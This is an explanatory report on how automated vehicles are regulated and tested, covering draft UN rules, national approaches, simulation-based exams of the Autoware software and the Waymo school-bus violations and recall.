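Two further proposals would fill a gap in the rules by addressing problems like those in Wuhan and San Francisco. The European Commission suggested requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. The UK raised the possibility of requirements for what a system must do when expected remote support doesn't arrive.

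Handing control to a person also raises problems. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC warned that readers could take one paragraph to mean that a system must start the handover whenever the user asks. They want the handover to start only if the user is available to drive. If the user is still not properly engaged when the time for the handover runs out, the system would have to cancel it. The system would then bring the car to a safe state or, if the user had asked for the handover, could go back to driving as before. They would also replace the requirement that the user touch the steering wheel with a requirement that the user be in a position to operate the controls.

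### How a manufacturer proves that it complies

The co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the UN forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

In a safety case for the school bus duty, a manufacturer might claim that its vehicle stops for every stop arm it could meet in its design domain. The manufacturer would divide this into smaller claims: that the cameras detect the arm in any light the vehicle may drive in, that the software stops the vehicle in time, and that the vehicle detects when something blocks a camera. It would support each with results from simulation, test tracks and public roads. An assessor might object that every bus in the simulation was clean and new, and ask for more evidence.

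The safety management system applies to the whole company rather than to a single product. It covers development, production and use on the road, and Sidley reports that it must undergo periodic independent audits, internal and external. Consumer Reports considers it significant that the draft requires both a management system and a safety case for each feature, because software updates can make one-off documents out of date.

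To verify the documents, authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or extra tests. They also assess whether the test environments are suitable, including how closely a simulation resembles reality.

They also need a way to handle crashes during testing, given the duty not to cause collisions. Under a proposal from the engineering association SAE, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the manufacturer would have to find the root cause of every collision in its road tests or in an authority's confirmatory tests. If the system contributed to a collision, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how it had dealt with the cause. This is a sensible reading of an otherwise absolute duty, since one crash in development would not permanently bar a vehicle from approval.

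Root causes may be harder to find in the newest systems. Japan told the drafting group in October that some manufacturers use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from perception to decision. Such a model can respond flexibly and depends less on detailed maps, but investigators may struggle to see why it made a decision or to reproduce what happened. Japan proposed examining whether these systems need their own requirements. The Netherlands suggested an audited management system for AI, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It would regulate how a company handles data, training and changes to its models, and updated models wouldn't each need a new approval. This would be another process requirement, and an assessor couldn't learn from it why a particular car hit an obstacle.

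The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported ratifying the global technical regulation but objected to how much of it concerns process. It argued that process rules do not establish a minimum level of safety and that the result depends on the reviewer's judgement. It also complained that the draft regulates even the qualifications of individual simulation staff without specifying how much validation is enough.

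Consumer Reports worries that without independent review, a safety case becomes a form of self-attestation, in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough for public roads. It wants the US regulator to evaluate safety cases itself or require independent experts to do so.

The Alliance is right that approving a process does not set a minimum level of safety. But companies can design a vehicle to pass a fixed test, whereas an assessor who reads a safety case can ask about dangers the test's designers didn't think of. That advantage depends on the assessor's expertise and independence, so Consumer Reports' proposal addresses the more serious problem.

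The UK has found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no corresponding provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions correspond to no requirement. Two authorities could therefore assess the same vehicle against different criteria. The UK asked whether to align the assessment section with the requirements, simplify it or remove it.

### Who is the competent and careful driver?

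The draft guidance on the new rules does not prescribe a way to measure the "competent and careful driver". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed wording that treats the phrase as a general concept for comparison. Under this wording, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, taking account of national differences. They may combine several approaches, such as comparisons with a reference driver and comparisons of behaviour, and no approach is presumed to be better than the others. Data about human drivers should be selected and interpreted with care.

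Whether a standard tests required behaviour or harm rates can decide whether a vehicle passes. Suppose vehicle A creeps past 3% of loading school buses and injures four children per million encounters, while careful drivers would injure six.

- **Crash data:** vehicle A passes, because it injures fewer children than careful drivers do.
- **A reference driver:** vehicle A probably passes as well. It is moving so slowly that it can stop for a child at least as well as the model driver can.
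- **Behaviour:** vehicle A fails, because a careful driver does not pass a loading school bus.

The separate duty to obey traffic rules should still keep vehicle A off the road, whichever method its maker prefers. But that duty doesn't help in a case like the Santa Monica collision, where the car was below the speed limit before it braked. The car compared well with the reference driver in that case, while a comparison of behaviour might find that it should have slowed down earlier, so the manufacturer has an obvious reason to prefer the reference driver.

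Consumer Reports accepts comparison with a human driver as a general concept but calls it insufficient by itself. It wants objective criteria that manufacturers can use to certify their vehicles and the regulator can use to check them. The Alliance, which represents carmakers, has also complained that nobody has defined a measurable benchmark. It would rely on the test of unreasonable risk until better metrics exist, while Consumer Reports wants enforceable standards and independent checks.

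There is a reasonable case for the flexible approach. A motorway lorry and a slow city shuttle need different skills, and a method that works well for emergency braking may be useless for judging whether a vehicle gives cyclists enough room. A single compulsory method would also let companies design their vehicles around a known test. An authority could keep this flexibility and still ask a manufacturer to commit to its methods before seeing the results, and to explain any case where two methods give conflicting results.

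According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance adds no requirements, and only the regulations have legal authority. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that the UN forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027 at the earliest. Regulation 185 should already be in force by then, so authorities might receive their first applications while the guidance is still a draft.

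### Europe, Britain, China and the United States

No major market relies on a harm rate alone. The markets differ more in how precisely their rules describe behaviour and in who makes the final decision.

| Rules | What they set | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | A mixture of general safety tests, behaviour and process, without a harm rate | A type-approval authority or a designated assessor |
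| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A mixture of behaviour, some of it with numbers, process and a non-binding death rate | A national type-approval authority |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A mixture of a general level of safety, legal driving and process, with safety principles to supply detail | The Secretary of State |
| China's national standard | Behaviour and process, in more detail than the UN rules | The industry ministry |
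| US federal law | Performance standards for vehicles and equipment, but none for how an automated system drives | The manufacturer first, and the regulator if it suspects a defect or a breach |

**European Union.** The EU regulation, which the European Commission amended in March 2026, goes further than the UN rules in describing what an assessor should examine. The Commission's 2022 text has separate parts for critical situations, failures, the edges of the design domain and the minimal risk condition. It also gives principles for deriving test scenarios from the conditions in which a vehicle will drive. According to the recitals on EUR-Lex, authorities need criteria for judging whether a manufacturer's safety concept covers the relevant scenarios. Manufacturers and authorities therefore start from the same framework, even if they disagree about a particular scenario.

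But a required behaviour does little if nobody checks it. ETSC welcomed the draft EU act's requirement for vehicles to anticipate danger, but objected that the act did not explicitly include anticipation in the assessment. Anticipating danger is the behaviour at issue in the Santa Monica collision.

**Britain.** The law commissions that designed the British system considered three possible standards for a vehicle: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. The contents of their report, on the Scottish Law Commission's site, show that some people they consulted thought all three too low. Others raised the fair distribution of risk and the need for a measurable standard.

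Britain's 2024 Act requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The principles must also aim to make the country's roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles, which is close to a positive risk balance. The government began collecting evidence for the principles in June 2025 and planned to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027.

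Under the Act, a vehicle drives "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low, whereas the UN draft requires compliance. The British version is more realistic, since no vehicle will read every sign correctly. It also replaces a required behaviour with an acceptable violation rate, so the safety principles will have to help an authority decide what that rate is.

**China.** China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the country's national regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions. A test method that China presented in September 2025 suggests how detailed such provisions could be. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2025), it tests whether a vehicle obeys the same traffic rules as human drivers, using 398 criteria across 12 core driving tasks. Testers combine simulation, closed tracks and real roads.

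Examiners could apply such criteria much more consistently than the standard of "competent and careful". But manufacturers can also design vehicles to meet the listed criteria, and a vehicle that meets all 398 may still do something dangerous that the list does not cover. The criteria are therefore most useful alongside a general test, which the UN rules already include.

**United States.** No federal standard yet covers how an automated system must drive. A manufacturer certifies that its vehicle meets the existing standards and can then sell it without federal approval of its driving. States and cities may restrict where it operates. The federal regulator, NHTSA, can order a recall if it later finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk.

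Many Americans seem to want more than this. In a Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 adults in December 2024, 68% thought safety standards should be stricter for automated vehicles than for ordinary ones, and 3% thought they should be less strict. In the same survey, 79% at least somewhat supported a "vision test" to show that a vehicle can detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver can. Such a test would be a behavioural requirement, and it would probably be easier to make objective than a test of overall driving skill.

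NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. It opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 that will run for at least a year. Possible chapters include safety cases, remote assistance, behaviour after a crash and work with emergency crews, and these topics cover many of the gaps in the UN rules.

The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, could have more effect. It would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a clearer federal framework. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before January 2027, when the next Congress begins. Consumer Reports wants federal law to leave states and cities their powers, because local officials deal directly with school zones and emergency crews.

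Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own regulations. But manufacturers may adopt the UN approach to stay consistent across markets. A US company that wants to sell in countries applying Regulation 185 will have to write a safety case for them, and would then find it hard to argue that producing one for NHTSA was impractical.

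## How can behaviour be tested before deployment?

An assessor who reads a manufacturer's safety case still needs to know how the vehicle drives, preferably before it carries passengers. University of Michigan researchers have developed a two-part test. The first part is a set of fixed exercises, like a human driving test. The second is a long drive through simulated traffic, which gives an estimated crash rate. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published the results of applying the test to Autoware, an open-source automated driving system.

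### An exam in 14 driving skills

The exam covers 14 skills, which Liu and colleagues call behavioural competencies, including responding to a car that cuts in from the next lane. To build the cut-in exercise, the researchers extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public set of traffic recordings. Each test case specifies the gap between the cars when the other one starts to move across and the difference in their speeds. From these, the researchers calculate the gentlest braking that would avoid a collision. They grade the case by comparing this with how hard human drivers braked in the recorded cut-ins.

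| Grade | Braking needed | Share of human drivers who braked harder than the lower limit | Used in the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 0.27 m/s² | All who braked | No |
| Low risk | 0.27–1.96 m/s² | 80% | Yes |
| Medium risk | 1.96–4.41 m/s² | 10% | Yes |
| High risk | 4.41–7.06 m/s² | 1% | Yes |
| Infeasible | Over 7.06 m/s² | Beyond the grip of tyres on a dry road | No |

The cut-in exercise has 36 cases, concentrated where the risk is higher. The other car cuts in at a constant speed and doesn't react to the car under test, which makes the case easier to stage on a track. Each case is run three times because the software may respond differently to the same situation. If the car under test has a collision in any run, it fails the competency, and failing any one competency means failing the exam.

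Autoware passed six of the 14 competencies and failed the other eight. It avoided every collision when a car cut in, a car drifted over from a lane going the same way, it followed another car, a stopped car partly blocked its lane, a pedestrian used a marked crossing, or a traffic light changed.

| Failed competency | Cases | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses away from a marked crossing | 33 | 79% |
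| Oncoming vehicle drifts into the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Another vehicle turns left across the car's path | 99 | 56% |
| Another vehicle merges into a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Car turns right | 37 | 32% |
| Car merges into a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Another vehicle turns right in front of the car | 72 | 3% |
| Car turns left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% |

The pedestrian result is the most alarming. The car was travelling at only 5 m/s (18 km/h), yet it hit the pedestrian in 78 of 99 runs. It gave way in six and got past first in the other 15. In the collision with the longest warning, the car was nearly 24 m away when the pedestrian started to cross. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to respond and then braked gently, at 2 m/s², would have stopped within 14 m.

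Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users instead of making it detect them, so bad sensors did not cause the collisions. It had no collisions in 150 runs with a pedestrian on a marked crossing, but it apparently didn't predict that people might cross anywhere else.

Autoware would hit fewer than 79% of such pedestrians in real traffic, because the exam leaves out trivial cases and a real pedestrian might stop or jump back. But the car also collided in 21 of the 27 runs the researchers had graded as low risk, so the hard cases don't explain the result.

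### What a pass shows

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. By the rule of three, Autoware's 108 clean cut-in runs rule out only failure rates above about 3%. If a car met a cut-in this difficult once every 1,000 miles, a 3% failure rate would cause 30 crashes per million miles, ten times the total human crash rate that Liu and colleagues use.

Even the 3% figure is too optimistic, because repeated runs of the same case are not independent. In the exercise with a left-turning vehicle, each of the 99 cases had the same outcome in all three runs. If repeats add no information, the cut-in exercise amounts to 36 trials and rules out only failure rates above about 8%. An examiner should therefore usually spend extra time on new cases rather than repeats. About 3,000 different cases without a collision would lower that limit to 0.1%, which is practical in simulation but hardly practical on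 a track.

Liu and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion by assuming that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. Each passed case therefore counts as evidence for a range of similar gaps and speeds, and this range is smaller for riskier cases. They add cases until the ranges covered give 95% confidence that the car has the skill.

The assumption is reasonable for software whose responses change smoothly, but Autoware's responses sometimes changed abruptly. In one case with a right-turning vehicle, Autoware braked and avoided a collision in two runs. In the third run it never braked and crashed, although the time to collision at the start differed by only 0.01 to 0.03 seconds.

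The grading may also overstate how demanding the test was. At least 70 of the 108 cut-in runs came from medium-risk or high-risk cases, yet only two runs required braking harder than 2 m/s², possibly because the car nearly always began to brake immediately. It braked at about 2 m/s² every time, whatever the situation required, so its pass doesn't show that it can brake hard when it has to.

A car passes if it avoids a collision, no matter how it does so. Autoware passed the exercise with a partly blocked lane even though it squeezed past the stopped vehicle in a third of the runs, once with only 24 cm to spare. It also passed the car-following exercise while staying at least 5.5 seconds behind the car in front, a gap that would encourage other drivers to cut in. Liu and colleagues classify each run on a scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative, but the classification doesn't affect whether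 the car passes.

The exam also doesn't test whether a car obeys the law, except in the traffic light exercise. Vehicle A, which creeps past loading school buses, would pass if it hit nobody. A regulator could add a school bus exercise that a car passes only if it stops short of the bus and waits until the arm folds back. Because the exam assumes that the car's equipment works, the regulator would also need separate tests with deliberate faults.

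An earlier version of the study, published by Liu and colleagues in May 2025, also reported that Autoware passed six of 14 exercises, but not the same six. In that version, Autoware failed 14 of the 46 cases then in the cut-in exercise and passed the exercise on merging into a roundabout. The roundabout exercise had 40 cases in both versions, but in 2026 Autoware collided in four of them. The researchers had changed how they selected cases, so the different results may reflect the exam as much as the software. A regulator that wants to compare vehicles, or versions of one vehicle, has to keep the method fixed.

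### Making rare dangers common

An exam can't provide a crash rate, because its cases don't occur with the same frequency as they do on the road. Simulated traffic can, but crashes are so rare that most of the computing time would go to simulating uneventful driving. The Michigan researchers use importance sampling, a statistical method that simulates dangerous events more often than they would normally occur and then corrects the estimated crash rate for the difference.

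Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the vehicle under test crashes in 20% of those cut-ins. Its true crash rate is 2 per 100,000 encounters. An ordinary simulation would need five million encounters to produce 100 crashes. If the simulator instead makes the cut-in happen in half of encounters, 1,000 encounters will produce about 500 cut-ins and 100 crashes.

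The raw crash rate of 10% is far above the true rate because the simulator made cut-ins 5,000 times more common than they really are. To correct for this, each crash should count as 1/5,000 of a crash. The 100 crashes in 1,000 encounters then count as 0.02, which gives a true rate of 2 per 100,000 encounters.

In general, let P(x) be the probability of a traffic situation x on real roads and c(x) the chance that the vehicle crashes in it. The true crash rate is the sum of P(x) c(x) over all situations. If the simulator produces each situation with a different probability q(x), we can multiply and divide by q(x) without changing the sum:

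crash rate = Σ P(x) c(x) = Σ q(x) × [P(x) / q(x)] × c(x)

The right-hand side is an average over situations from the altered simulator, with each crash weighted by P(x)/q(x). The method works only if the altered simulator can still produce every situation in which the vehicle might crash, because the average leaves out any crash the simulator can't produce.

The method becomes harder to use in heavy traffic, because the weight for a whole drive is the product of the ratios for every altered decision. Suppose the simulator alters 200 decisions and each ratio is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2. The average weight is 1, but a typical drive has a weight of about 0.96^100, or 0.017. The estimate then depends on a few drives with very large weights, which may not occur in the test. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes this as a severe problem for complex scenarios.

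*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that tests an automated car by altering the behaviour of selected vehicles around it. At each moment, the program calculates how likely each possible manoeuvre by a nearby vehicle is and how likely it would be to cause a crash. It multiplies the two figures, adds up the results for each vehicle, and alters only the behaviour of the vehicle with the highest total. In a motorway simulation, this changed fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres around the car under test.

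Feng and colleagues checked importance sampling against ordinary simulation on two simulated driving systems. Both methods gave the same overall crash rate for each system, and they also gave the same rates for five types of crash in the one system where these were compared. Importance sampling needed about 500 times fewer tests for one system and 6,000 times fewer for the other. One system crashed about once every 513,000 miles and the other about once every 1.5 million miles, so importance sampling can measure crash rates as low as those of human drivers, at least on a simulated motorway.

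Testing that concentrates on dangerous manoeuvres saves less time when the vehicle fails in situations nobody expected to be dangerous. The program has to predict which manoeuvres will cause crashes, using a model of how people drive. Suppose the vehicle in the cut-in example also has a software fault that makes it crash in one of every 10,000 ordinary encounters. Its true crash rate is then 12 per 100,000. But a test of 1,000 encounters includes only 500 ordinary ones, so there is a 95% chance the fault never appears and the estimate stays near 2 per 100,000.

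This is a realistic worry. Liu and colleagues themselves cite a study in which more than 90% of automated vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. An examiner should therefore combine tests in altered traffic with a lot of ordinary simulated driving.

### What the simulated drive found

Liu and colleagues tested the driving software Autoware in a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, which has three roundabouts and six junctions with traffic lights. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps in randomly varying traffic. To produce more crashes, the researchers multiplied the chance of each predicted collision by 3,000, up to a cap, and then weighted the results to correct for the increase. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan, who have about 3 per million miles.

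The simulation counts any contact as a crash, while official records miss many minor human crashes. But even if people had ten crashes for every one recorded, Autoware would still crash 100 times as often as they do. Importance sampling was hardly needed to show this, since at Autoware's crash rate, ordinary simulation would produce about 30 crashes in 10,000 miles.

The drive also revealed specific faults that the set exercises could easily have missed. When another car edged into a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a new path and then got stuck, but only when the two cars were in a particular relative position. The researchers reported the fault and Autoware's developers fixed it. In another case, the car stopped in the middle of a junction for a vehicle facing a red light, because Autoware's prediction software did not account for traffic lights.

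The estimated crash rate applies to daylight, good weather and speeds up to 30 mph, and to a car that always has everyone's position. The rate would probably be higher with real sensors. The 2025 version of the study reports the same crash rate and notes that the researchers left out laps in which the car got stuck. Leaving out those laps is defensible when estimating a crash rate, but the whole problem in Wuhan was cars that stopped in traffic, so a regulator should ask for the number of stuck cars as a separate result.

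Liu and colleagues chose Autoware because anyone can download it, and they accept that it may perform worse than systems like Waymo's, so none of this is evidence about commercial robotaxis.

### Does simulated traffic match reality?

A crash rate estimated in simulation is only as accurate as the behaviour of the simulated drivers around the car. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, explain that simulated drivers must perform each manoeuvre as often as real drivers do. If dangerous cut-ins are half as common in the simulation as on the road, the estimated rate of cut-in crashes will be half the true one.

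Standard traffic models were built to study congestion, so they contain no crashes. The Michigan researchers therefore gave each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while. To check the model, they ran the simulation without the automated car. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records, with a similar mix of crash types.

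This check shows only that the researchers' adjustment worked, because they had changed the chances of human error until the simulation matched those records. A stronger check would adjust the simulation to match one city's crashes and then use it to predict another's. The comparison also covers only crashes between human drivers, so it can't show whether the simulated drivers respond realistically to an automated car, for example when it brakes for no obvious reason.

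A simulation can miss failures that happen in reality or produce failures that don't. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls missed failures "false confidence" and spurious ones "false alarms". False confidence is the more serious error because it can put a dangerous vehicle on the road, while false alarms waste engineers' time. Most of the 235 studies reviewed in the paper tried to make simulations more realistic. Only 61 measured more than one kind of difference from reality, such as both sensor data and driving behaviour.

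More realistic images don't guarantee that a simulation will give more accurate results. Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that what matters is whether the vehicle would pass and fail the same cases in reality. An examiner can check this by running some cases both in simulation and on a track, but should not rely only on the overall rate of agreement. Suppose a vehicle fails six of 100 cases on the track. The simulation reproduces two of those failures, misses four and adds one false alarm. The two methods agree in 95 cases, but the simulation has missed two-thirds of the real failures.

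### Track tests and reconstructed crashes

Simulation is one of several methods, and each includes different parts of reality.

| Method | What is real | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Track test with dummies | The car, its sensors and its brakes | There is time for only a few cases |
| Track test with virtual traffic | The car and its brakes, and sometimes its sensors | The virtual road users may behave unrealistically |
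| Reconstruction of a recorded crash | The events that led to the danger | The people in the recording can't react to a different driver |
| Simulated traffic | Usually only the software | Everything depends on the models of people, sensors and vehicles |

Liu and colleagues tried a track test on a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving. They chose two exercises, one with a left-turning vehicle and one with a pedestrian away from a marked crossing. Dummies of a car and a child rode on motorised platforms low enough for a car to drive over. The Tesla travelled at 20 mph and passed all five cases in each exercise.

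The commercial car did well in an exercise that Autoware usually failed, and it had to detect the dummies with its own cameras. But ten passes rule out only failure rates above about 26%. Liu and colleagues present the exercise only as a demonstration that outsiders can test a commercial car.

In the test with virtual traffic, a real Lincoln running Autoware drove around the empty track while a computer simulated the other vehicles. The car crashed in ways similar to those in the simulation. In one crash, it had a green light and braked too late for a virtual car that ran a red one. This is evidence that the simulation represented the car's movements well, but not its sensors, because the researchers again gave the software the positions of the other vehicles.

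They could also have added the virtual vehicles to the car's camera images. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared several ways of combining real and simulated parts, using a small-scale vehicle indoors. Mixing real and virtual surroundings made the vehicle's perception more realistic than simulation did, without making the tests less safe. Researchers would still have to confirm this with full-size cars on roads.

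Waymo combines most of these methods in the collision avoidance tests that Kusano and colleagues describe. Its scenarios come from human crashes and near-crashes, its own test driving, and experts' knowledge of the vehicle and the places where it will operate. Staff act out many dangerous events on a track while a car records them with its sensors. Engineers then replay the recordings to new software in simulation, which exposes the software to realistic sensor noise. They check the simulated results with further track tests. For events that are hard to stage, Waymo increasingly uses computer-generated sensor data.

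Waymo used these tests to help decide when to begin driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco. In situations where even a good driver would sometimes crash, Waymo's comparison with a model driver is fairer than the Michigan exam's rule of zero collisions. But the Michigan rule is easier for outsiders to apply, and it doesn't depend on a model the developer built.

The Michigan exam can't produce a crash rate, and neither can Waymo's tests, because Waymo doesn't weight its scenarios by how often they occur. Waymo also leaves sensor failures to other tests. The Michigan simulated drive estimates a crash rate, but its sensing is much less realistic than in Waymo's tests. A regulator would ideally want a simulated drive with realistic sensor data, and track tests to check a sample of the results.

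### Which situations to include

Liu and colleagues point out that the types of crash in their 14 exercises account for 63% of the crashes reported in the county around Ann Arbor in 2021. This is a reasonable starting point, but covering a type of crash is much easier than covering the situations that lead to it. None of the pedestrian exercises includes someone lying in the road, using a wheelchair or running out from behind a parked car.

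The number of cases grows very quickly as testers add detail. Suppose an examiner repeated the 36 cut-in cases with five kinds of vehicle, four kinds of weather, three levels of light and three shapes of road. Testing every combination would take 6,480 cases for this one skill. Covering each pair of these conditions at least once would take only 20 combinations, or 720 cases, but could miss faults that appear only when three conditions coincide.

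Kusano and colleagues say Waymo's collection of scenarios converges to a representative set as the company adds to it. An outsider could check this by taking the next 100 near-crashes the test fleet records and counting how many match a scenario already in the collection. If 20 of them don't, the collection is clearly incomplete. This check would still miss dangers too rare to occur during testing.

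Before the exam, developers need to know which skills it covers and how the examiner will mark them, but they don't need the exact gaps and speeds. The examiner can choose new ones for each exam, just as Liu and colleagues vary the traffic on every simulated lap to make the test harder to game. After the exam, the examiner can release the failed cases so that engineers can fix the faults, and then replace those cases with new ones.

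Choosing test cases at random doesn't help much if a developer can keep retaking the test. A vehicle that fails 1% of all possible cases has a 94% chance of passing at least one of three random sets of 50. The examiner should therefore count failed attempts, or require more cases after each one.

### Testing again after an update

A software update can fix one skill and damage another, so the old version's results don't automatically apply to the new one. Feng and colleagues note that a changed vehicle may need to be tested again from scratch. Kusano and colleagues allow several weeks to test each new version, which is one reason Waymo relies so heavily on simulation. The Michigan simulated drive took about 936 hours, or 39 days, but more computers could shorten this because each lap is separate.

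An examiner can save effort by giving the old and new versions of the software the same cases and looking only at the results that change. If the new version fixes 12 cases and breaks three, the total improves, but engineers can still see which three failures to investigate. Developers will gradually tune their software to cases they see repeatedly, so the examiner needs a second set of cases the developers haven't seen to decide whether the new version passes.

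Track tests are too slow to repeat in full for every update. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) warns that importance sampling may not give an accurate crash rate when the number of tests is strictly limited, and suggests choosing cases that represent as many similar ones as possible. For small updates, it would make sense to track-test mainly the cases the change is likely to affect, plus a few random ones.

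### Who should run the tests?

Liu and colleagues want independent organisations to test vehicles without relying on any knowledge of the software. They argue that developers publish few details of their own tests, which makes it hard for the public to trust the results. Their proposal would probably benefit test centres like their own, but their argument is good, because a developer that designs, runs and scores its own tests can favour itself at every stage, even unintentionally.

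The Tesla test shows that independent testing on a track needs little cooperation from the developer. The researchers attached only a positioning device to the car and sent it no information. Independent simulation is harder. Autoware's code is public, but a commercial developer would have to hand over its software or let an outsider supervise the test. The developer is also likely to have the most accurate simulation of its own sensors.

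As a practical compromise, an independent examiner can choose the cases and the developer can run them in its own simulator. The examiner then repeats a random sample on a track. If the simulator gives the wrong result in 10% of cases, a sample of 50 will almost certainly include at least one of those cases. If it is wrong in 2%, the chance is 64%. The examiner should also repeat some cases just outside the conditions in which the simulated vehicle failed, since a small error in the simulator is most likely to hide a real failure there.

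## How can compliance be checked once machines are in service?

A vehicle that passed every test before release can start breaking a rule after a later update. In autumn 2025, after a software change, Waymo's cars more often drove past school buses that were loading or unloading children. The case is unusually well documented because many of the buses had cameras and NHTSA published much of its file.

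### The school bus case

Waymo explained the cause in its defect report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In mid-September 2025 most of the fleet received a software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

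The cars thus had two reasonable rules but gave priority to the wrong one. An inspector who could read the company's ranking of rules, as Censi and colleagues propose, might have noticed the problem before an update exposed it. But the update may not explain every violation. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025, months before the update.

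NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after learning from a media report that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus in Atlanta on 22 September (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The car came out of a side street to the right of the bus and paused. It then drove round the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo replied that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle and that it kept a safe distance from the children. NHTSA thought earlier incidents of the same kind were likely, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

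The Austin school district in Texas had better evidence. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. By 20 November 2025 it had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. Five of these came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo said it had updated its software. Some of the cars in those five cases may still have had the old version, because the update did not reach the whole fleet until 17 November.

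The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until it could guarantee compliance, and Waymo declined. The head of NHTSA's defects office asked in an email whether Waymo would pause at those times and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed a recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software.

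The violations continued. On 1 December a Waymo car passed a bus that had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to the school police chief in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025). In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours of tests with two cars, but at least two more violations followed. Such a test can help engineers recognise different patterns of lights, but it is far too short to measure a rare fault, because even 200 approaches without a violation would rule out only violation rates above 1.5%.

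NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, describes how a remote assistant's mistake led a Waymo car to pass a school bus on 12 January 2026. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, in clear daylight, and it did what the recall remedy required until the assistant wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. The remedy could therefore have worked as Waymo intended without preventing this violation, which came from a different part of the system.

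Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) describes a further violation in Austin on 25 March. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. It did so because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). The agency has not yet found that the remedy was inadequate.

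### Waymo's defence and the human comparison

Waymo points out that none of these incidents involved a collision. Its chief safety officer, Peña, says in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that Waymo is safer around school buses than human drivers are. Waymo also told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

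Waymo also said in December 2025 that its cars had proceeded cautiously when no one was present, but The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026) reports that children were visible in seven of 22 recordings of the incidents. In one, a car slowed but did not stop while an adult and a child crossed in front of it.

People break this rule too. Five human-driven vehicles passed the bus on 12 January, four while the Waymo car was standing still and one just behind it. Austin recorded 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year before the cameras and now records just over 7,000. If a school year has about 175 days, the current figure works out to one violation per bus every 13 school days.

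These counts do not show whether Waymo's cars did better or worse than human drivers, because nobody has published how many of either met a loading bus and stopped. They can be compared roughly by mileage. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) reports 24 Waymo violations between August and mid-January, and more than 7,000 violations in total. Waymo's share was about 0.3% if the total covers the same five months, or 0.7% if it covers a year. Its share of the city's driving was probably smaller. By June 2026 Waymo had driven only 21 million miles in Austin, over more than a year, and the city's roughly one million residents drive more than that in a day at the US average of about 27 miles each.

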